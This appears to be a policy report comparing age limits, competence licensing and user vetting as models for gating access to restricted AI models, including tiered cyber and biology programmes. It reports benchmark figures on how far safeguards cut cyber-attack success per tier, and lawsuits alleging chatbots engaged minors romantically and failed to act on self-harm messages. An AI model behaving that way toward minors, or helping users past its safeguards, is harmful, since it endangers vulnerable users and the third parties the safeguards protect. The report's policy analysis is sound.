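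Age is easy to check in a workplace, because the employer meets the worker and a birth certificate is usually enough to prove the worker's age. A test of judgement would need an examiner and agreement on what to test, and applicants could memorise the expected answers. But checking age is harder for a chatbot company, which never meets its users and has to ask for documents, get the information from another company or estimate their ages. All of these methods have drawbacks, including for adults, who may have to give up some privacy to show that they are not children.

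The premise that age limits treat people equally is partly right. A manager can't waive an age limit for a favourite, and everyone who lives long enough gets past it. This makes an age limit fairer than, for example, a permanent bar based on nationality. But waiting harms some people more than others. A teenager who can't use a slicer until 18 loses very little, while a talented young programmer who can't use a good coding model for three years may lose a lot. The exemptions also make the rules less equal, because they let a farmer's child do work that a warehouse worker's child can't.

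The argument is strongest when a risk falls mainly on the young person, differs a lot by age, and comes from an activity that can wait. Companion chatbots meet the first condition and possibly the other two.

### Which chatbots children may use

Most age rules for AI concern companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many of these rules followed the deaths of teenagers. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes lawsuits over users aged 13 to 17. One was Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who spent his last months in a virtual romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot from Character.AI. The family of another, 16-year-old Adam Raine, alleges that ChatGPT flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI contends that it directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

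These cases are evidence that some teenagers were in serious danger while using chatbots. We can't infer from them how common such harm is, or whether a 17-year-old is at greater risk than a 19-year-old in similar distress. A lawmaker who wants to act anyway can either keep children off chatbots or require chatbots to respond to them differently.

In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill that would have barred under-18s from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. The governor vetoed it, in a message quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature. A milder bill, SB 243, became law that year. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, a company that knows a user is a minor must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

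Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Raine, and OpenAI supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law lets companies admit under-18s to companion chatbots, but with these default settings, as listed in the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026):

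- the chatbot does not carry memories of earlier conversations into new ones;
- push notifications are off;
- a single session lasts no more than an hour;
- the child spends no more than two hours a day with the company's companion chatbots.

Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. The rules loosen slightly at 16. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds may go back to a stored conversation if the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law requires companies to let parents shut off access completely for children under 16, but not for 16- and 17-year-olds.

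Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent certain chatbot behaviour towards children. For example, the chatbot must not claim to be conscious or human, express romantic interest, encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, or suggest ways to hide its use from parents. It also must not encourage self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. A company that doesn't want to determine its users' ages can apply the child protections to everyone.

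Like the rules for 14- and 15-year-old workers, Adam's Law lets young people take part but limits their hours and what the other party may ask of them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. It also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, as CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) notes. Unless a company acts early, this seems to leave six months in which neither the old three-hour reminder nor most of its replacements will be compulsory.

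Other lawmakers want to keep children away from companion chatbots altogether. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would stop companies from offering them to under-18s, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In Congress, the GUARD Act would do the same nationwide. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April. The bill would also bar chatbots from posing as therapists, doctors, lawyers or financial advisers.

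An earlier version of the bill would have required everyone who used any AI chatbot to have an account and verify their age, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. The committee narrowed this to companion chatbots. Users could show government identification or rely on information they had already given to a bank, an app store or the maker of their device's operating system. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but still had concerns about the security of this data.

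A rival Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, would leave more to families, through parental consent and parental controls that vary with the child's age. By August a Senate committee had advanced four proposals on children's online safety, and the House had passed a package that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

California has imposed a four-year ban on the manufacture and sale of toys with chatbots for children under 16, as Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports. A Colorado law requires companies that offer conversational AI services to estimate users' ages from January 2027, using commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. In Australia,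 industry codes that the online safety regulator registered in 2025 require companion chatbots to keep sexual material, and material that encourages suicide or self-harm, from under-18s.

Companies also set their own age rules. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT from age 13, with extra restrictions on content such as sexual or violent role-play. In September 2025 it introduced controls that let parents block a teenager's access at set hours and turn off ChatGPT's memory, voice and image features. Two months later Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

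All these rules depend on what counts as a companion. The GUARD Act covers chatbots *designed* to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. California's definition covers those *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, with exceptions for some business, research and technical chatbots. California's wording probably covers more products, and it fits the risk better, because a lonely teenager can become attached to a general assistant even if its developer built it for homework and office tasks.

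### Protecting the user and protecting other people

Child labour laws and companion rules mainly protect the physical and mental health of the young people whose choices they restrict. Some provisions also protect others. A 17-year-old who drives for work may not carry more than three passengers at a time, and Adam's Law covers chatbots that encourage a child to hurt others. The safeguards on Mythos 5.2 and GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly protect people other than the user, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an attacker might shut down.

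Age is a much weaker ground for access to dangerous capabilities, because these put other people at risk. We usually let adults take more risks with their own safety, so it makes sense for a rule that protects the user to relax at 18, but turning 18 doesn't give anyone more of a right to endanger a hospital. Similarly, California lets parents extend the two-hour limit because they can accept some risks on behalf of their own child, but they can't do so on behalf of the hospital's patients.

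The two kinds of rule also differ in how much damage one evasion can do. An age limit that keeps most children away from slicers prevents most of the injuries, and a child who lies about their age mainly endangers themselves. But one malicious person who gets a model to write working attack code may harm thousands of strangers. A rule meant to prevent this has to keep out people who intend harm, like the malicious expert among the four applicants, and age is almost no guide to intentions.

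A supporter of age limits could reply that teenagers may be more impulsive, may not know the law, and are harder to hold responsible for damage. These are decent reasons to make a minimum age one condition among several, as driving law does, but they don't justify letting someone into a restricted tier on age alone.

### The 15-year-old applicant

The 15-year-old among the four applicants wants to confirm that a published flaw affects a particular system. Existing age rules offer little guidance on this request. A US company may employ the student to write software for up to three hours on a school day. The hazardous occupations orders deal with physical dangers such as machines, explosives and radiation, so none of them covers breaking into computers. If the student asked a companion chatbot, Adam's Law would limit the length of the conversation, but its list of forbidden conduct doesn't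 mention software flaws. Anthropic's age limit would keep the student out of the Claude app whatever the question.

It is more useful to ask who could get hurt. Comparing version numbers poses little danger to anyone, so refusing the student because of age would stop them from learning without protecting anybody. Working attack code is mostly a danger to other people, and that danger is much the same whether the student or a 30-year-old stranger has it, so the developer should apply the same security rule to both.

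Running the code against a live system adds a risk to the student, who may not realise that testing someone else's computer without permission can be a crime. The EU's concern about young people who are unaware of risks applies well here. Following the model of the exemption for student-learners, a school could set up practice machines that it owns, agree in writing on the exercises and have a qualified teacher supervise them. The AI model could then help the student attack only those machines. A 15-year-old could learn more this way than an unsupervised adult with a basic account, with less danger to other people, because permission would depend on the machines and the supervision as well as on the student.

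## Permissions earned by showing competence

Student-learners work under supervision until they show they can do the job safely, and many permissions for adults depend on similar proof. A competence-based permission lets people do an activity once they have passed a test or worked well under observation. A test measures ability more directly than an age limit, but someone has to decide what safe work involves, examine every applicant and notice when a skill has faded.

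Driving, operating a crane and using hazardous pesticides all require some proof of competence, and lawmakers have divided the job of checking it in three different ways.

### Learning to drive in stages

New Zealand introduced the first full graduated driver licensing scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and most US states now have one. A learner may drive only with a fully licensed person in the car. A driver on a restricted licence may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence removes those limits.

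Northern Ireland started the UK's first graduated driving licence scheme on 1 October 2026. According to The Independent's *Young drivers face new restrictions in historic road safety overhaul*, learners must spend at least six months preparing for the practical test and complete a training programme, recorded in a logbook. Once they pass, they can drive alone, including on motorways. Auto Express' *Graduated driving licence scheme launched in the UK* lists the remaining limits. For six months, drivers under 24 may not carry passengers aged 14 to 20 between 11pm and 6am, with exceptions for family members and for trips with an experienced driver in the front seat. All new drivers must display an "R" plate for two years. Breaking the rules can bring three penalty points and a fine of up to £1,000, and drivers who get six points within the two years lose their licence.

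Only the practical test in this scheme measures competence. After that, the limits expire with time, whether or not the driver has improved.

### What the stages do to crash rates

Masten, Foss and Marshall published the best-known evaluation in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2011. They analysed fatal crashes in every US state for each quarter from 1986 to 2007, and compared quarters in which a state had a graduated scheme with quarters in which it had none. State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011) reproduces their results for the stronger schemes, which restricted both night driving and passengers:

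| Age of driver | Fatal crash rate compared with no scheme | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 combined | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

The fatal crash rate was much higher to begin with at age 18 (46.2 per 100,000 people a year) than at age 16 (28.2), so a modest percentage rise at 18 can cancel much of the gain at 16. The combined result is compatible with either a useful reduction in fatal crashes or no reduction.

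*National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, a doctoral dissertation (Masten, 2011), estimated that specialised licensing for teenagers had prevented a net 544 involvements of 16- to 19-year-old drivers in fatal crashes over 12 years, or about 45 a year. Nearly 5,000 drivers and passengers of those ages were dying nationwide each year. The combined result is uncertain, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate.

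Other studies look more favourable partly because they stop at 17. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found 30% fewer fatal crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds in states with "good" laws than in states with "poor" ones. It sensibly used drivers aged 30 to 59 to adjust for other influences on road deaths, but it could not detect harm that appears at 18.

Deaths might rise at 18 because some teenagers delay getting a licence. Most US schemes apply only to new drivers under 18, and *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that some experts suspect teenagers wait until they can skip the restrictions. They would then start driving alone with less practice. About a third of American drivers get their first licence at 18 or later, according to the AAA Foundation (2017), a road safety research body. Australian schemes typically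 cover new drivers up to 25, according to *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018), so waiting a year or two doesn't get anyone out of them.

Comparing crash counts before and after a new law can mislead. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* describes a study by Kaafarani and colleagues of a 2007 law on new teenage drivers, in which crashes fell by 37% among 16- and 17-year-olds. Crashes also fell by 15% among drivers aged 25 to 29, whom the law should hardly have affected. If the teenagers would otherwise have followed the older group's trend, the law reduced their crashes by closer to 26%.

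None of this evidence is experimental. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* includes a 2011 review of 34 studies on graduated licensing, none of them a randomised trial. States don't adopt licensing laws at random, and a state that tightens its rules may also be improving its roads or policing.

### Whether the driving test itself helps

These evaluations measure the combined effect of a waiting period, practice, a test and limits on risky trips. For AI, we would like to know which part produces that effect.

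*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's driving test in 2018. Ohio requires applicants under 18, but not older ones, to complete 24 hours of instruction, eight hours of driving with a professional and 50 hours of practice, and to hold a learner permit for six months. Drivers licensed at 16 had about 130 crashes per 1,000 in their first year, compared with 180 for those licensed at 18 and 131 for those licensed at 21 to 24.

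Each failed attempt at the test before passing was also associated with 8% more crashes in the first year, after adjusting for age, time with a permit, and neighbourhood income and education. This is decent evidence that the test measures something relevant to safety, but weaker evidence for compulsory training, because people who put off getting a licence may differ in ways the adjustments miss, such as how much they drive.

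Research on driver training alone is discouraging. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* cites a review of nine studies that found no compelling evidence that high-school courses reduce crashes, and some evidence that they increase crashes by getting teenagers onto the road sooner. In a large trial in DeKalb, Georgia, published in 1983, trained drivers had fewer crashes for about six months, but the benefit disappeared within a year or two. Masten examined seven components of graduated licensing schemes and found a net benefit from some version of each except the required number of supervised hours. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a randomised trial in Pennsylvania that will assign 999 learners to professional lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated course, and may resolve some of the uncertainty about training.

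Limits on driving in risky conditions have better support than mandatory hours of instruction, so an AI developer that borrowed from driver licensing would have more reason to copy the restricted stage than the instruction requirement.

### Cranes, forklifts and pesticides

US construction law requires crane operators to be assessed twice. The requirement is in *Operator training, certification, and evaluation*, a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety.

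A trainee may operate a crane only while a trainer watches continuously, usually with a direct line of sight. The trainer may take one break of up to 15 minutes each hour, after telling the trainee exactly what to do in the meantime. Even under supervision, trainees may not do some jobs, including lifting people, working close to power lines and lifting a load with several cranes at once.

A crane operator must pass a written and a practical test to work without a trainer. The written test covers the controls, how to calculate what the crane can lift in different configurations, what to do about power lines, and whether the ground will bear the load. In the practical test, the operator has to spot faults, manoeuvre the crane, apply its load chart and shut it down safely. The examiner is usually a private testing organisation, accredited by a nationally recognised agency that reviews it at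 least every three years. Some state and local governments issue licences instead, and an employer may run its own tests if an outside auditor approves them. A certificate from an accredited tester lasts five years and is valid with other employers, but one from an employer's own programme becomes void when the operator changes jobs.

Then the employer must evaluate the operator on the actual work. Someone who passed on the right type of crane may never have used the boom length the job requires or made a "blind" lift, in which the operator cannot see the load. Under the rule, no certificate or degree can by itself make a person qualified. OSHA also dropped a requirement to certify operators separately by lifting capacity, though testers may still do so (OSHA, 2018). This made the outside certificate a little broader, so the employer's check matters more.

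Forklift operators are certified by their employer, with no outside examiner. According to OSHA's *Powered Industrial Trucks (Forklift) eTool*, the employer trains the operator, judges whether the operator is competent and signs the certificate. It must repeat the evaluation at least every three years, and must retrain an operator who drives unsafely, has an accident or near miss, moves to a different type of truck, or faces a relevant change in the workplace. This is cheap, and the employer knows the building. But an employer with lorries to unload has more reason than the crane rule's outside examiner to pass people who aren't ready.

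US pesticide law separates the decision about the product from the decision about the person. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classifies some pesticides for restricted use, and generally only certified applicators, or people working under their supervision, may apply them. A state agency usually certifies applicators under a plan that the EPA has approved, and its standards for commercial applicators must meet or exceed the federal ones, according to J. J. Keller's *Certification plans*. EPA's *Pesticides; Certification of Pesticide Applicators* (2017) is the most recent major revision of the federal standards.

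A commercial pesticide applicator qualifies for particular categories of use, such as crop pest control, which is listed in J. J. Keller's *Commercial applicator certification categories* (2022). Private applicators, who are mostly farmers treating their own crops, must know how to choose an application method, how to stop a chemical drifting onto other land, what the law requires and how to supervise uncertified helpers, according to J. J. Keller's *Standards for certification of private applicators*.

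| Permission | What the applicant shows | How narrow it is | When it lapses | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Control of a car and safe behaviour in traffic | Ordinary cars on any public road, with limits at first | Limits end after a set time, and retests are rare | Licensing authority or court |
| Crane certificate and evaluation | Knowledge and skill in two tests, then ability on the actual job | A type of crane, then a configuration and set of tasks | Certificate after five years | Testing organisation, or the employer for its own site |
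| Forklift certificate | Safe driving under the employer's eye | A type of truck in a particular workplace | New evaluation within three years | Employer |
| Pesticide certificate | Knowledge of hazards, methods and law | Categories of use | After at most five years | Certifying agency |

It is hard to tell how many deaths the crane rule has prevented by comparing counts from before and after it. Fatal crane accidents are rare enough that the yearly total varies a lot by chance, and the total also depends on how much construction is under way. The employer's duty to evaluate operators took effect in February 2019, about a year before the pandemic disrupted construction. Like the driving studies, a convincing study would need a comparison group, such as similar work that the rule doesn't cover.

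### What licensing costs

The people a test keeps out aren't always the dangerous ones. In Ohio, 38.5% of applicants from the poorest and least educated tenth of neighbourhoods failed their first driving test, compared with 25.4% from the top tenth. New drivers from the poorer neighbourhoods also had more crashes, so the test wasn't simply unfair to them. But people who can't afford lessons will find any such test harder. The crane rule deals with part of this problem by making employers pay for certification and letting operators take the tests in any language they understand.

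Economists have studied the wider effects of licensing in occupations such as hairdressing, dentistry and building work. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing reviewed this research and found that stricter rules usually went with higher prices, while only a minority of studies found better quality. Much of the research compares states with stricter and looser rules, which may differ in other ways, and it tends to measure quality as customers experience it. A crane licence mainly protects people under the load, who aren't the customers, and rare disasters have little effect on average quality. The findings are a good reason to expect an AI user licence to raise costs and exclude capable people, but they provide little evidence about whether it would prevent serious accidents.

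An AI licence could also protect established firms. If large security companies helped write the exam, they might fill it with procedures that only a large company follows, and an independent researcher would fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Accident and malice

All these schemes were built to prevent accidental harm. Learning to read a load chart helps a crane operator who wants the load to arrive safely, but someone who wants to drop it on a passer-by can learn the same chart and pass the same test.

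Suppose 1,000 people apply to use a permissive security model and 10 of them intend harm (the numbers are invented). A skills test fails 300 of the 990 honest applicants but only one of the malicious ones, because they studied hard for it. Accidents should fall, because the test excludes the least skilled users. But nine of the ten attackers still get in, and they now make up 1.3% of users instead of 1%.

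An exam could still exclude the malicious people of most concern, because AI may add most to what novices can do. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon but knows no biology would not pass a test meant for working biologists. Competence therefore seems a useful extra condition where the main fear is an unskilled attacker. It is less useful in computer security, where plenty of attackers are already skilled. The exam would also have to be supervised, since an applicant at home could ask another AI model for the answers.

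A licence can also help indirectly. It gives the user something to lose, and the gatekeeper knows whose access to revoke after an incident. But these benefits come from knowing who the user is, which a developer can establish through vetting without testing anyone's skill.

### When the tool does more of the work

An AI agent can choose its own steps after a short instruction, unlike a crane, which moves when the operator pulls a lever, and this changes what a test of the user should cover. Once a model can write and run attack code by itself, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber does for approved users, the test should focus less on whether the user could have written the code and more on whether they know which systems the owner has agreed to let them test, can tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and will stop the model if it moves onto someone else's network.

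People still need some old skills to check an AI system's work. In Anthropic's biology trial, described earlier, Mythos 5.2 overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing research. A trained biologist has a fair chance of noticing this mistake, but a beginner who relies on the model would probably accept its assessment.

AI models also change quickly, which makes certification harder. A crane certificate lasts five years, but Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within 2026, so an exam on operating one model would be out of date almost immediately. The forklift rule has a better approach. It requires retraining when the type of truck or the workplace changes, whatever the date on the certificate. An equivalent for AI might require a new check when a model gains the ability to act on live systems, but not for every new version. The crane rule similarly lets an employer move an evaluated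 operator to other equipment if it can show that the new machine doesn't require substantially different skills.

### Europe's duties on AI competence

The EU's AI Act contains two duties about competence. Both fall on organisations, and neither gives a user a licence.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. It originally required providers, which develop or sell AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work, to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff, to the best of their ability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, as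 the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the law prescribes no standard course, certificate or routine inspection in advance. This is closer to asking companies to encourage competence than to testing their staff. The guidance warns, however, that a lack of literacy could count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

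The other duty, set out in paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, is more demanding. A deployer of a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. As in the crane employer's evaluation, the competence has to fit the actual job. Authority matters too, because an overseer who understands a mistake but can't stop the system is not much use. But the Act doesn't say how to test an overseer, and the privacy association IAPP reports that companies often offer an organisation chart and assume that is enough.

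The duty isn't binding yet. According to the law firm Cobalt, the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for certain uses in fields such as recruitment, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, an organisation in the EU must do something to develop its staff's understanding of AI, but no general rule in the Act requires users to pass a test before using a powerful model.

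### The researcher and the hospital

A competence test suits the independent researcher, one of the four applicants, better than almost any other rule because it doesn't require an employer to vouch for them. A portable certificate like the crane operator's would also let them apply to several AI companies without starting again. But they lack the second half of the crane scheme, in which someone who knows the job checks that this person can do this particular work. The owner of the system under test could supply part of that check by agreeing in writing which machines the researcher may attack and how. If the researcher works only on a private copy of the software, an accident would hurt nobody else, so there is little reason to demand an exam.

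A malicious expert could earn the same certificate as a well-meaning one, and might even score higher. To tell them apart, a developer needs evidence about their intentions, or at least a good way to catch abuse afterwards.

The hospital's security team would probably fail, and a simple pass-or-fail rule would leave patients exposed because the staff lack training. The supervised stages of the older schemes are more useful here than their exams. The team could start with the version check, since it can do little damage. It could then run a working demonstration of the flaw on an isolated copy of the affected system under an outside specialist's supervision, much as an uncertified worker may apply a restricted pesticide under a certified applicator. The team should not be allowed to run the demonstration on the live network, just as a trainee crane operator may not lift people, because a mistake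 could shut down equipment that patients are using. If the hospital needs that test, it can hire someone competent to run it.

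## Vetting of users for restricted AI models

Companies that restrict AI models, like people who hire penetration testers, need to know more about a person than whether they are skilled. The companies rely mainly on vetting to find this out.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) compares vetting users with the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank must confirm that a real person is behind each account, learn what that customer's normal activity looks like, and examine risky customers more closely. US law gave banks a strong reason to do this by making them liable for what malicious customers did with their money. Helton isn't sure whether Anthropic vets people out of concern for safety or to protect itself from lawsuits.

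The AI companies' vetting programmes are fairly good at checking applicants' identity and employment, but much weaker at assessing their intentions. A passport and a selfie can confirm who an applicant is, and a company register can confirm that a firm exists. Nobody can check intentions directly, so whoever grants access has to infer them from what the applicant has done before.

### From chosen partners to open applications

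Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which opened Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that secure critical software. In June it announced about 150 more, Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, and that as far as the company knew, no developer had built them.

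Security workers could apply to a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which gave approved users fewer blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the programme when it still had only one level. Approved users could use the models for "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but no one could use them for work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

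In October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers. By then, Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high severity. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the partners' figure comes from only 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

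These results are good evidence that vetted defenders can do a lot with a strong model, although some of the flaws might have been found without it. They provide very little information about whether vetting keeps malicious people out, because Anthropic picked the partners itself.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
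|---|---|---|---|
| What it is for | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
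| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and mass destruction of data. The programme also leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place. Most operators of critical infrastructure belong in Defense Access, because operating a power grid, for example, doesn't by itself give a company reason to practise attacks on power grids.

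Anthropic tested what Opus 5.5 could do under each tier's safeguards, using ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model tried each challenge five times per tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that, for users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 attempts succeeded.

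That is a success rate of 68%, almost the same as the model's 67.6% without safeguards. On this benchmark, the success rate rises most between Defense Access and Red Team Access, and a malicious user who reached Red Team Access would gain almost all of the model's capabilities. The benchmark doesn't measure the remaining differences between Red Team Access and Specialized Access, such as the blocks on deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems. The four successes under Defense Access also matter, because that tier has the lightest vetting.

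### What applicants have to show

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, scans, mobile driving licences and employee badges don't count. Persona, a separate company, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example during an appeal. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work and accepts the programme's terms.

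To get Red Team Access, a company with its own testers must prove that it has a serious security programme, such as by showing a current security certificate or a scheme at least a year old that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It must also name the team's leader, give the team's approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. As evidence of skill, it must provide professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report.

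A specialist testing firm can qualify more easily, with either a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in its own name in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic's vetting is partly a test of competence, since it accepts qualifications that other organisations award. A track record is also weak evidence of trustworthiness, because someone who has reported security flaws for years could have sold them instead.

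Applicants must also state that they have certain security controls in place, because a thief who steals an approved account gets its permissions without any vetting. The requirements rise with the tier:

- For Defense Access, users need more than a password to log in, and the organisation must replace its API keys (the codes that let programs use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed.
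- Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins. It also requires devices that the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.
- Specialized Access adds a single login system for the whole organisation and malware protection on its devices.

Anthropic vets the organisation and leaves the vetting of most individual users to their employer. The employer does the background checks and vouches for them to Anthropic. An approved organisation can add people up to its limit without reapplying, but in the two higher tiers they must belong to the team named in the application.

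Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data on cloud systems they control.

### Work for clients

By default, approval covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its customers needs a separate approval for each service or product.

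Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the applicant's staff use the model and the customer receives only a finished report or repair that they have reviewed. It also accepts products for defensive work whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. In October it was only taking expressions of interest in such products. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model, because these would give the model's abilities to people Anthropic hasn't checked.

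### Reasons for refusal

Anthropic can refuse applicants it does not suspect of wrongdoing. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* gives possible reasons, such as that the organisation's main business is not defensive or that Anthropic cannot confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, which depends partly on the law where it operates. It takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes.

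Even an honest company can fail on the last two counts. These reasons are still sensible because vetting is meant to predict how someone will use the model, and honest employees can't always control that.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used. Rejected applicants keep their access to the general models and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw or narrow anyone's access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

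### OpenAI's version

In May 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had the three levels described earlier, with GPT-5.5-Cyber at the top. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security. Organisations could instead state that their own login system resisted phishing.

By late November the scheme was part of a product line called Daybreak. Users without approval get standard safeguards. The next tier is Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as analysing malware, and the highest is Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply to OpenAI only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception.

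The same approval permits less as models improve. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red loosens the standard safeguards. Red isn't enough for GPT-6 Cyber, which requires another approval and a check of the customer's security setup, so the three levels that existed in May have in effect become four.

Anthropic therefore offers an approved individual its strongest cyber model, Mythos 5.2, but still blocks its use for many attacks, while OpenAI offers somewhat older models with fewer refusals. Anthropic's approach is more useful to defenders if safeguards are reliable. If they aren't, OpenAI's is safer, because a user who gets past them gets a weaker model.

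OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, trust, risk and intended use. It also considers their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which concerns usefulness rather than honesty. Differential access similarly gives priority to defenders on whom many people depend. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract can't guarantee approval. It limits Daybreak to internal work and directs companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme.

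Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user also has to switch it on. This is an easy way to keep approved people from using the permissive settings for work that doesn't need them.

### Biology programmes and Google

Fable's biology safeguards create the same need to vet scientists. According to IntuitionLabs, Fable 5.1 passed requests that Anthropic considered dual-use to the weaker Opus 5, including some in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Many researchers routinely work on these subjects. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a biology access programme developed with the US government. This Life Sciences Verification Program was at first invitation-only, but researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through it.

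Anthropic also has a team plan for scientists, which *Expanding support for scientists* limits to principal investigators, or people in equivalent posts, at academic and nonprofit institutions. Once verified, they can add the researchers in their labs. The plan offers more use of Claude, so a mistake in vetting does little harm. A similar rule for access to dangerous biology capabilities would be much riskier, because one verified investigator could admit a whole lab. It would also shut out independent scientists.

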